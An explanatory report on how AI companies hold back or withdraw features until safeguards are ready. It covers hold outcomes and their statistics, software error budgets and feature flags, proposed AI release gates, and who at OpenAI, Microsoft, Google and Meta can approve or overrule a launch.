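Dates in news reports are not always reliable enough for a table like this. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, says the Instagram function lasted a week, but Meta's own timestamps show just over three days. The hold on adult mode could be dated from December 2025, when OpenAI missed its launch date, or from 26 March 2026, when Tech Newsday published *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026). The table should use the earlier date because OpenAI was already citing its age check then.

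The outcomes divide as follows:

| Outcome | Before launch | After launch | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6 (75%) | 2 (29%) | 8 (53%) |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped | 0 | 3 (43%) | 3 (20%) |
| Still off | 2 (25%) | 2 (29%) | 4 (27%) |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Without Gemini and Apple, companies kept six of 13 holds (46%), dropped three features (23%) and had four still off (31%).

Features held back before launch were later released with safeguards more often than features withdrawn after launch. This is plausible, because a company that has announced a feature usually still wants to sell it, while one that has just been through a scandal may prefer to abandon it. But there are very few cases, and if both groups were equally likely to be released with safeguards, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

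The four unresolved cases could also change the share of holds that companies kept. If all four features came out without their safeguards, companies would have kept eight of 12 completed holds, or 67%. The kept holds with known dates lasted three to 15 months, so Google Earth's four months is not unusually long.

### Why there are no broken holds

Companies kept their promises in all eight completed holds, but most of the promises were too vague to break. OpenAI wanted to "refine" its deepfake mitigations, Google wanted to improve Gemini significantly and Apple wanted to make improvements. Almost any release would satisfy conditions like these. Outsiders could compare fairly specific conditions with the result only for Recall and Claude's browser agent, and even Anthropic gave no target for its attack rates.

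Chance adds more uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. Using Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples, the interval for eight kept holds out of eight is about 68% to 100%. If there were also two broken holds that nobody has noticed, the count would be eight out of ten and the interval roughly 49% to 94%. Companies could then be breaking anywhere from about half of their holds to about one in 17.

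How the cases are classified matters about as much. If the Gemini and Apple holds count as broken, because neither Google nor Apple demonstrated better accuracy, the record is six out of eight and the interval runs from 41% to 93%.

These intervals also assume that the cases are independent and drawn at random, but the cases are neither. Six of the 15 come from OpenAI, so the count partly measures one company's habits, and all 15 come from American companies. The cases also weren't selected from a full list of holds, which is a more serious problem than the small number of cases.

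### The cases that nobody sees

A count of known cases misses any hold that a company never disclosed. These could include kept holds, where a company holds back a feature for a year and then releases it with good safeguards, and broken ones, where it fails to finish a planned safeguard and releases the feature anyway.

Chappidi and Singh's study suggests how hidden cases may differ from public ones. Besides analysing AIAAIC entries, they surveyed people who build or oversee AI systems and collected 12 cases of abandoned projects. Of the abandoned systems in the database, 85% had already been deployed. Most of the projects in the survey ended earlier, while people were still defining the problem, collecting data or evaluating the model. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 database cases but in only three of the 17 from the survey.

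Those 17 include five projects that went ahead although the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned them. None of the five respondents cited ethical concerns, and a project that someone wanted to stop differs from a feature on hold. The survey also had only 28 eligible respondents, who volunteered through professional networks. Still, it is direct evidence that organisations overrule internal objections without the public hearing about it.

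News coverage also skews the count. Popchanovska and colleagues expect lawsuits and fines to be over-represented in their data, because companies seldom publish internal repairs and a company's silence or delay rarely produces an article. The same bias probably explains why nearly half the cases in the table are withdrawals after launch. Reporters noticed Google Earth's tool within hours, but they would have had nothing to report if Google had quietly kept it off.

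The effect on a count can be large. Suppose that companies keep 60 of every 100 holds and break 40. Outsiders learn about half of the kept ones, because companies like to describe new safeguards when they release a feature, but they learn about only one in ten of the broken ones. They would see 30 kept holds and four broken ones, an apparent success rate of 88%. In general, if k is the true share of kept holds, and a and b are the chances that outsiders learn of a kept and a broken hold, the apparent share is

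**ka / (ka + (1 − k)b)**

If companies broke four holds in ten but the apparent rate of kept holds was 88%, a sample of eight completed holds would contain no broken ones about 37% of the time. The perfect record in the table therefore doesn't rule out that many broken holds.

The bias could run the other way if broken holds often caused scandals and kept holds attracted no attention. That seems less likely for this table, since most of the evidence for the eight kept holds comes from the companies' own announcements, but nobody has measured a or b.

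### Records that would give a real rate

To measure how often holds last, researchers would need to list each hold when it begins, before anyone knows how it will end. Medical researchers do the same when they register clinical trials in advance, which makes it harder for failed trials to go unreported.

Large AI companies probably already have most of the information needed to count holds. The history of a feature flag can show when staff created it, when they turned it on and for what share of users. The records of a release gate can show which safeguard the company required, what threshold it set and how the safeguard scored. A list of exceptions can show which launches a manager approved despite an unmet requirement. Someone with all three could identify each hold and check whether the safeguard was ready on the day of release.

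Outsiders cannot see these records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that companies have little incentive to share what they learn from their incidents. It suggests that reporting rules could help, such as a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI that called for companies to send the authorities a root-cause analysis of each serious incident. Such reports might reveal that a missing safeguard contributed to a harm. But nearly all the holds they added to the count would be broken ones, because they would not cover holds that ended without an incident.

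*AI Debris* (2026) proposes that organisations file a formal report whenever they withdraw a high-stakes AI system. It suggests that governments require this through procurement and licensing, since voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough. Such reports would improve the record of withdrawals, particularly if companies had to state the condition for bringing the system back and update the report later. Features held back before launch would need a separate rule, because they were never withdrawn.

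Two easier steps would not need the companies' cooperation. Editors of incident databases could add a field for whether a withdrawn feature returned, and check each withdrawal again after six and 12 months. Researchers could also review the 52 cases that Chappidi and Singh excluded, identify the systems that organisations updated or reinstated, and find out which safeguards came with each update or return.

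If the true rate were about 80%, a random sample of about 60 completed holds would be enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points. An independent auditor could draw that sample from the confidential records of several companies and publish only the totals.

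## What software delivery practice shows about release gates

AI companies rarely publish how they decide to release a feature, but software engineers have written publicly for years about release gates for ordinary code. Large internet services change their software every day, so their staff have often seen which gates work and which ones people bypass. Most of this experience concerns crashes and outages, so it applies only partly to features that work as designed but still hurt people.

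### Error budgets

Developers and operations staff often disagree about when to release software. Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running, explains that developers want to launch features, while operations staff want nothing to break when they are on call. These goals conflict because most outages follow some kind of change. *Embracing Risk*, a later chapter, adds that companies judge the two groups by different measures, and that the outcome may depend on who negotiates better.

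An *error budget* replaces much of this negotiation with a number. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives a model policy for a game service, which works as follows:

1. The company sets a reliability target, for example that 99.9% of requests must succeed.
2. The remaining 0.1% is the budget. If the service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail.
3. Monitoring software counts the failures over the previous four weeks.
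4. While the count is within the budget, developers can release new versions.
5. Once the count exceeds the budget, the team stops all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. Releases resume when the service meets its target again.

Suppose that 20 requests to a service fail on an ordinary day, or 560 in four weeks, and that releases stop when the four-week total exceeds 1,000. A faulty release then breaks 5% of requests for eight hours. The service receives about 12,000 requests in that time, so about 600 fail, the total rises to about 1,160 and releases stop. If nothing else changes, releases can't resume until those 600 failures drop out of the four-week count. But if the team halves its ordinary failures to ten a day, the total falls by ten each day and is back to 1,000 after 16 days. The developers can therefore shorten the freeze by making the service more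 reliable.

The rule settles disputes because both sides accept the target and the consequence before they know whose release will be affected. Google reports that it also leads developers to ask for more testing themselves when the error budget is nearly gone, since another failure would stall their own launch. OpenAI had no such rule for sycophancy when it launched its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

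An error budget needs people with the authority to enforce it. According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, everyone with a stake in the product must approve the reliability target (the service level objective, or SLO), and the organisation must commit in writing to act on it. The reliability team must also be able to stop a launch. Under Thurgood's policy, disagreements about how the budget is calculated go to the chief technology officer.

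People can still weaken the gate without bypassing it. A team that has trouble launching features may loosen the target. This is sensible if users would not notice the difference, but an impatient manager can also do it just to get a release through. Some teams ration their exceptions instead. Course notes on DEV Community, a site for programmers, describe "silver bullet" tokens, which let the holder propose a release after the budget has run out. The tokens do not renew, so each exception uses one up, and everyone can see it. The notes give no figures on how well this works.

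If developers keep writing code during a freeze, unreleased changes pile up, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterwards. An error budget can also run out too late for the team to respond easily. In one Google Cloud scenario, it runs out on day 20, when the team can no longer practically undo two weeks of daily releases.

### Where one failure is already too many

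Error budgets rest on the idea that perfect reliability is the wrong goal for almost every product. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Some harms from AI features should be treated as exceptions too. Grok made about 4.4 million images in nine days, and at that volume a 99.9% target would have allowed about 4,400 abusive ones. The budget would then have refilled without undoing the harm to the people pictured.

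Google makes a similar distinction within a single product, between faults that might cause the same number of errors. If an address book sometimes fails to load profile pictures, engineers should fix it soon. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers work on the fault.

AI harms are also harder to count than software failures. A failed request usually leaves an error in the server's records, but when an image tool fulfils a request to undress a stranger in a photo, the server records a success. As in a trial release, the company can count only the harms that someone recognises.

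Error budgets work better for less serious faults in AI features. A company could limit how often an age check turns away adults or an image filter refuses a harmless request. False news summaries fall in between. Apple could have set a maximum error rate before restoring its summaries, but a single false headline can harm the person it names.

### Kinds of feature flag and how they decay

Hodgson's 2017 guide to feature flags distinguishes four kinds by their purpose and by how long they should last:

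| Kind | Purpose | Usual life | Possible use in an AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release flag | Keeps unfinished code off | Days or weeks | Hiding photo uploads before launch |
| Experiment flag | Gives different users different versions | Hours or weeks | Comparing two versions of a chatbot |
| Operations flag | Lets staff turn something off in an emergency | Short, though some emergency switches stay for good | Withdrawing an image tool |
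| Permission flag | Limits a feature to certain users | Often years | Offering a feature only to paying adults |

A flag that holds back a feature for safety usually starts as a release flag but may have to last for many months. During that time programmers change the surrounding code, and the people who remember why the flag is off may leave. Nobody tests the feature with the flag on unless the company arranges it, because users only run the software with the flag off. Flags also interact, and ten on/off flags can produce 1,024 combinations, more than most teams will ever try.

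In *Feature Toggles: Practitioner Practices and a Case Study*, Rahman, Querel and colleagues (2016) examined 39 releases of Google's Chrome browser over five years and a spreadsheet in which developers tracked the maintenance of feature flags. They found that flags let the team release quickly while it worked on longer projects, but also left developers extra code to maintain.

Uber built a tool to clear such code away. In *Piranha: Reducing Feature Flag Debt at Uber* (2020), Ramanathan, Clapp and colleagues report that between December 2017 and May 2019 the tool prepared changes to remove 1,381 outdated flags, 17% of the total. Developers accepted 65% of the changes without editing them. Neither study looked at flags that hold back a feature for safety. Removing those flags carries a particular risk, because whoever does it must choose which setting to make permanent, and the wrong choice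 would release the feature.

Hodgson suggests giving flags expiry dates, and mentions teams whose tests fail if a flag is still in place after its date. If a flag is holding back a feature for safety reasons, the expiry date should prompt a review of the safeguard rather than automatic removal of the flag.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after it reused an old software flag. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

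Knight's order system once used a function called Power Peg to split a customer's order into smaller ones. The function stopped when a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight reused Power Peg's flag for a new trading feature, whose code it intended to replace Power Peg's. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

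The feature went live on 1 August and worked correctly on seven servers. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

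In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made matters worse because orders carrying the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. A rollback helps only if the earlier version is safe, which Knight's was not. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

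### Google Cloud, June 2025

Thirteen years later, Google had an outage because new code lacked a flag. Google Cloud rents computing power to other companies, and its Service Control program checks whether each incoming request is allowed. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

On 29 May 2025 Google added a new kind of check to Service Control and installed it one region at a time. The check contained faulty code that would run only after a certain change in policy data, and nobody made such a change during the installation. On 12 June somebody did, and left some fields blank by mistake. Google's systems copied the change around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

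Engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Google had built a "red button", an emergency switch for the new check, and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. But the restarting programs overloaded a database in one of the largest regions, where recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the wider effects lasted about seven hours and reached companies including OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare.

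Google believes a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, a test environment, because staff would have turned the check on gradually, starting with internal projects. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) calls it curious that the code had an emergency switch but no flag, since engineers elsewhere usually build one on top of the other. The switch ended the crashes after they had spread worldwide, whereas a flag could have confined them to a few projects.

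Knight and Google both installed their code in stages, but the dangerous part did not run during those stages. The code for an AI feature on hold may likewise sit on the company's machines for months without causing trouble, but this does not show what will happen when users can reach it. A staged release has to gradually increase how many people use the feature, as well as how many machines have its code.

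Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests would still go through if a check broke. Failing open suits a check on usage limits, but a broken age check or abuse filter should usually fail closed and keep the feature off. Applying the habits of reliability work to a safeguard could therefore make it less safe.

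### Whether speed and stability conflict

The best-known research suggests that slower teams have more failures, which makes a gate that slows releases harder to defend. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, drew on more than 23,000 survey responses. In their 2017 data, the best-performing teams released code 46 times as often as the worst, and their changes were about one-fifth as likely to fail. The advantages of small changes probably explain part of this, but skilled teams may simply be good at both releasing often and avoiding failures.

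Faster teams do not always have lower failure rates. DORA, a Google research group that continues these surveys, divided teams into four groups in 2024. The fastest group reported failures in 5% of changes and the slowest in 40%, but the second-fastest reported 20%, twice the rate of the third-fastest.

DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI use went with a 1.5% fall in throughput, roughly the speed at which teams deliver changes, and a 7.2% fall in stability. For the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data. They found that greater AI use went with higher throughput, but still with more instability. These estimates compare two people with the same traits, environment and processes who differ in how much they use AI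 (quoted in RedMonk, 2025).

These associations come from people's reports about their own work, so they do not prove that AI caused the failures. DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises a DORA report from May 2026 in similar terms: organisations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews become more chaotic when they adopt AI. If programmers produce changes faster than colleagues can review them, a release gate has more problems to catch.

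The research offers only limited guidance on holding back features. In these studies, a change counts as failed when the team has to repair or undo it, so an image tool that makes fake nudes of strangers would count as a success until someone decided to withdraw it. The findings support releasing ordinary code in small steps, but they do not show that releasing a risky feature sooner makes it safer.

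### A rule that one critical failure blocks release

Unlike an error budget, some recent proposals for AI release gates allow no failures of certain kinds. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a score with such a rule for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The score can be calculated the same way for a single feature.

The gate combines four scores out of 100, covering behaviour in tests, the quality of the instructions and information the system receives, evidence that it complies with the rules, and the company's ability to monitor and control it. By default, a system needs 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". A critical failure caps its score at 64.

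Suppose a photo editor scores 96, 94, 90 and 88, an average of 92. In one test, however, it produces a sexualised picture of a real person, which the company has listed in advance as a critical failure. Bousetouane combines the scores with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does:

**(96 × 94 × 90 × 88)^(1/4) ≈ 91.9**

| Method | Score | Decision |
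|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 92 | Ready |
| Geometric mean | 91.9 | Ready |
| Geometric mean with the critical-failure rule | 64 | Blocked |

The separate rule is needed because changing the kind of average would not stop the feature. Even if the failed test had lowered the first score from 96 to 60, the geometric mean would be about 82 and the feature would be "ready with caveats". The tool also reports the uncapped score so that developers can see whether a blocked system is improving.

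Bousetouane, who works at the company behind the tool, tested the method on 12 configurations, using two fields (healthcare and finance), three models and two levels of supporting instructions and controls. The full score ranked failing configurations below passing ones in 98% of comparisons, against 97% without the cap. But the six blocked configurations had all scored below 57 before the cap applied, so the cap changed none of their scores and cannot explain the difference. The trial included no configuration with both a high average and a critical failure, the case the rule is meant for.

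The rule also depends on the quality of the tests. If a feature passes 200 independent critical tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of tests. More tests reduce this uncertainty but bring more false alarms. If an automated judge wrongly reports a critical failure in 1% of tests, a harmless feature has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 tests (1 − 0.99^200). If a gate blocks nearly everything, staff will soon look for a way round it, so a person should confirm each critical failure before the block becomes final.

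### A gate in use at a consulting firm

One proposed gate, described in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026), is already in use. Protom, an IT consulting firm in Naples, uses it to assess clients' systems for answering questions from document collections. The gate has four outcomes: release, manual review, block and "not evaluable". A single critical failure, such as a leak of personal data, blocks the release even if someone has set that test only to record failures. Missing evidence never counts as a pass, and consultants review every case that the gate does not approve.

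Clients' data is confidential, so Zeloni and colleagues published no results from these assessments. They tested parts of the gate on a public benchmark and in simulations. In one simulation, new versions were five percentage points worse than the old ones. A simple gate that compared pass rates released 29% to 42% of the worse versions, depending on the number of test cases. The stricter of the two settings they tried released 22% to 35%, but it also blocked or sent to review 24% to 49% of unchanged versions.

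The benchmark also showed that a cheap AI model did little better than chance at judging whether answers matched their sources, although its output was well-formed and its explanations were plausible. A company with a strict rule could still miss most of the failures if it relied on such a judge. Zeloni and colleagues therefore require human-labelled examples from each new field before a judge's scores can influence a release.

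The simulation tested the comparison between versions but did not test the rule on critical failures. So there is evidence that a real company uses this kind of gate, but no published evidence that the gate prevented harm there or that staff obeyed it under commercial pressure.

### Approvals that expire

A test result describes a feature on one day, and both the feature and its users change afterwards. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes a signed release approval with an end date. The document identifies the exact model, instructions and tools that the company tested. A system may go live only if all of these conditions hold:

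- The signatures are valid and the approval has not expired.
- No blocking problem is open.
- Every measured risk is within its limit.
- Access controls, monitoring, security and a means of rollback are in place.

Independent safety and security approvers sign the document. If the company makes a material change or the expiry date passes, the system must go offline until it has a new approval. Suppose a company approves photo editing for 90 days and replaces the image model after 40. The approval lapses that day, and the company has to test the feature again. With an ordinary feature flag, photo editing would stay on with the new model unless somebody turned it off.

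Features usually stay available until someone removes them, but a feature with an expiry date is withdrawn unless someone acts to keep it. This protects against forgotten safeguards and old test results. However, users can also lose a useful feature because an approver is on holiday, which is serious for blind users who depend on image descriptions. A company could reduce that risk by starting the review well before the expiry date.

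Eslamimehr checked a small mathematical model of the approval process and found that, under its assumptions, a system could not go live unless it met the required conditions. Eslamimehr also sent 840 test requests to ten AI models, but these measured the models' answers, not the approval process. The signing and rollback services exist only as specifications, so nobody has yet shown that the process works in a company.

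### Cheap to keep and cheap to end

Feature flags remove much of the technical difficulty of holding back a feature. Developers can keep releasing other changes while one feature stays off, which avoids the backlog that a general freeze creates. They can also install and test the held feature's code as they go. A company with good flags therefore has little engineering reason to release a feature before its safeguard is ready.

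But staff can end the hold just as easily by changing the same setting, and they can change a flag by accident. In May 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag, and the checks that should have forced a gradual rollout did not run. The incident lasted eight hours and 42 minutes. The rollback took only 26 minutes, but engineers started it more than six hours after the first alert.

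A company can make a hold harder to end by having its software block any change to the flag until a second person approves it. It can also log each change in a record that staff cannot edit. These measures would stop most mistakes and make a deliberate override visible inside the company. An executive with the authority to waive the gate could still switch on the feature the same day.

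## Who inside a company can keep a feature switched off

Whether an executive can waive a release gate on launch day depends on the company's rules about who decides. Four questions help to compare these rules:

1. Who makes the final decision?
2. Who can overrule that person?
3. Did the company write its criteria before it set the launch date?
4. Would anyone outside the company learn of an exception?

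The order in the third question matters because people who choose a threshold after announcing a date already know roughly what score the feature can reach. Publicity matters because an exception nobody hears about does the company little harm.

Companies reveal much less about who approves an image editor or a new voice than about who approves a whole model.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

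Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a panel of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The company's leaders appoint the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The leaders can also decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by delaying.

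OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees this work. When the board formed the committee in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of its four members, according to OpenAI (2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it the authority to delay model launches, Peters reported for The Verge. Computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs it, and Peters did not list Altman among its members.

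The committee's power later became part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the company's restructuring in October 2025. Under those agreements, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the Associated Press asked Kolter soon afterwards whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

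The framework covers "significant new features" if they make the existing reports on a model out of date. But it tracks only risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Erotic chat and uploads of strangers' photographs fall outside these categories, so the framework doesn't require the advisory group to review them.

OpenAI's written criteria are also incomplete. The framework defines levels of dangerous capability in advance and calls for staff to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. But it does not require them to publish the threshold or to choose it before the company sets a launch date.

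Outsiders would probably learn of a change to OpenAI's rules sooner than of an exception to them. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and the EU, commits OpenAI to publishing a changelog within 30 days of any material change to it. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, with redactions where necessary. Neither document commits it to announcing that the chief executive has overruled the advisory group. Employees are the most likely to notice, because they can request a summary of the group's recommendation.

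OpenAI adopted a stricter arrangement for its research in 2026. When its monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't have to prove danger to an executive first. OpenAI has not announced a similar rule for product features.

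In August, while OpenAI was rewriting the framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said the leaders for each risk all reported to the head of safety. The reporting line matters because a reviewer who answers to a product manager has more to lose by delaying that manager's launch.

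### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's process is closer to a release check for features, because it classifies what people will do with a system as well as what the model can do. The company's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* distinguishes restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI defines the restricted uses and periodically updates the list. Sensitive uses, such as those that could affect someone's legal rights or cause injury, get an additional review.

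Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a central check before release to verify that teams have dealt with the risks. Recent examples include a memory capability, which went through the sensitive-use review, and Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on the web. Microsoft says its staff tested realistic attacks on Browse with Copilot, added several layers of protection and launched it as a preview. Both features were released, which is to be expected of examples a company chooses to publish.

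Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. In 2022 the company announced that it would stop offering software that guesses people's emotions from their faces, citing privacy concerns and the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. The software was a feature of an existing product, and Microsoft removed it while applying a new version of its internal standard for responsible AI.

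The review did not prevent the problems with Recall. Microsoft already had its standard and its review process when it scheduled Recall for June 2024, but it changed the design only after outside researchers found the unprotected data. IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft's 2026 changes put more weight on oversight throughout a product's life and less on a single review before release. This suits AI agents, whose risks can change as they work with other systems. Reviewers' ability to withdraw a feature also becomes more important when approval before launch carries less weight.

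### Google's councils and Meta's automated reviews

The second version of Google DeepMind's safety framework named three review councils, two of its own and one belonging to Google. The third version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The councils may still exist and work as before, but a reader of the current framework cannot tell who would have to approve an exception.

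Google's older product reviews kept some features off. In 2021 Reuters reported that a panel of executives had blocked new features that analyse emotions, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures. In 2018 Google decided not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition tool until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. It is not public whether any such panel considered the Google Earth image tool in 2026.

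Meta's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which took effect in 2020, requires the company to carry out and document a privacy review before it introduces a new or modified product. For years, human reviewers assessed privacy and other risks, and product teams generally needed their approval.

In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for launch. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster with less scrutiny would increase risks.

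Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still examine "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. It also said that its Irish headquarters would continue to oversee products for the European Union.

Automation could improve reviews if it gave people more time for difficult cases. But the software would have to identify those cases from answers written by a team that wants to launch. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 proposed changes carry a serious risk, and the software sends 100 changes to human reviewers. If those 100 include 18 of the 20, reviewers can spend ten times as long on each change as they could when they reviewed all 1,000, but two seriously risky changes reach users without human review. If teams describe their projects favourably and the software catches only ten, the other ten reach users. A later audit would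 find some of these, but only after people had started using the features.

Muse Image's Instagram function is the kind of case a person should have reviewed, since its default setting and lack of notice would have been easy to describe in a questionnaire. Meta has not said whether people or software reviewed it.

The answers to the four questions differ considerably between the companies:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can overrule | Criteria before the date | Would outsiders learn of an exception? |
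|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, catastrophic risks | Chief executive or a delegate | Board of directors | For capabilities, but not necessarily for safeguards | Not necessarily |
| Microsoft, sensitive uses | Unclear after the review | Unclear | Categories of use, defined in advance | Not necessarily |
| Google DeepMind, catastrophic risks | An unnamed "governance function" | Unclear | Capability levels | Not necessarily |
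| Meta, product risks | Software for most projects, people for difficult ones | Unclear | Requirements issued for each project | Not necessarily |

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve certain releases by either company. Microsoft said in a 2023 statement that the two had set up the board's process in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, and had reviewed GPT-4 this way.

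Microsoft quietly tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India through its Bing search engine in 2022 without that approval, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The article summarises an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

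Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar claim in the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model, but later told the newspaper that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It acknowledged that the joint board had not reviewed these tests beforehand, but said the board approved them later.

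On paper, this was one of the strongest arrangements in the industry, because two companies had to agree and they had written the triggers before they had the product. But Microsoft ran Bing and could change what its users received, so the board depended on Microsoft to ask for its approval. If Bing's software had accepted the new model only with an approval signed by both companies, a team at Microsoft could not have started the test alone.

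The public learned of the exception about a year and a half later, from a former employee. Microsoft and OpenAI had long since released GPT-4, so it was too late to hold it back. A later approval also has limited value, because reviewers who find a problem can no longer prevent the first exposure.

OpenAI had said in 2023 that the joint board's role might evolve. The current Preparedness Framework gives it no part in OpenAI's decisions.

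### The launch date of GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party.

The Post reported that the team completed the tests in one week. OpenAI told the newspaper that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

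The parents of Adam Raine, a ChatGPT user, sued OpenAI over his death. They alleged in 2025 that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google presented new products. Other plaintiffs repeated the allegation that November. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. Plaintiffs write complaints to win a case, so the allegation needs support from documents or testimony.

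The two sides agree more than they seem to. A company can run every planned test in a week by assigning more people and computers, and OpenAI may have done so. But a rushed schedule mainly removes the time to act on a bad result. If a repair takes three weeks, a company that finds a fault two days before the launch must either delay or launch with the fault. Delaying is more awkward once people have been invited to the launch party.

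The tests covered catastrophic misuse, while the lawsuits concern emotional harm. Running the same tests for longer would not have shown whether a vulnerable teenager might come to depend on the chatbot.

OpenAI held back part of its May launch, keeping Advanced Voice Mode off for most subscribers until September. Staff who wanted more time for voice did not have to stop the whole launch, which may have made it much easier to persuade the company to wait.

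### How the written rules score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard.

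Go/no-go rules, which govern whether to go ahead, were among the frameworks' strengths. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on them, and six scored 75%. Fewer companies named the person responsible for a risk. Nine scored 25% or less on this, and only Microsoft did it clearly, by delegating authority to designated senior executives.

The results for five large developers were:

| Company | Go/no-go rules | Named risk owners | A body that can challenge management | Board risk committee | Protection for staff who speak up |
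|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 25% or less | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | At least 50% | 25% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less | 25% or less |
| Meta | 75% | 25% or less | 25% | 10% or less | 25% or less |

A company can score well for go/no-go rules by explaining in its framework how it decides, even if it doesn't state the number that a safeguard must reach. No company scored above 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum share of successful attacks. A company can therefore follow its procedure exactly and still choose the standard at the last moment.

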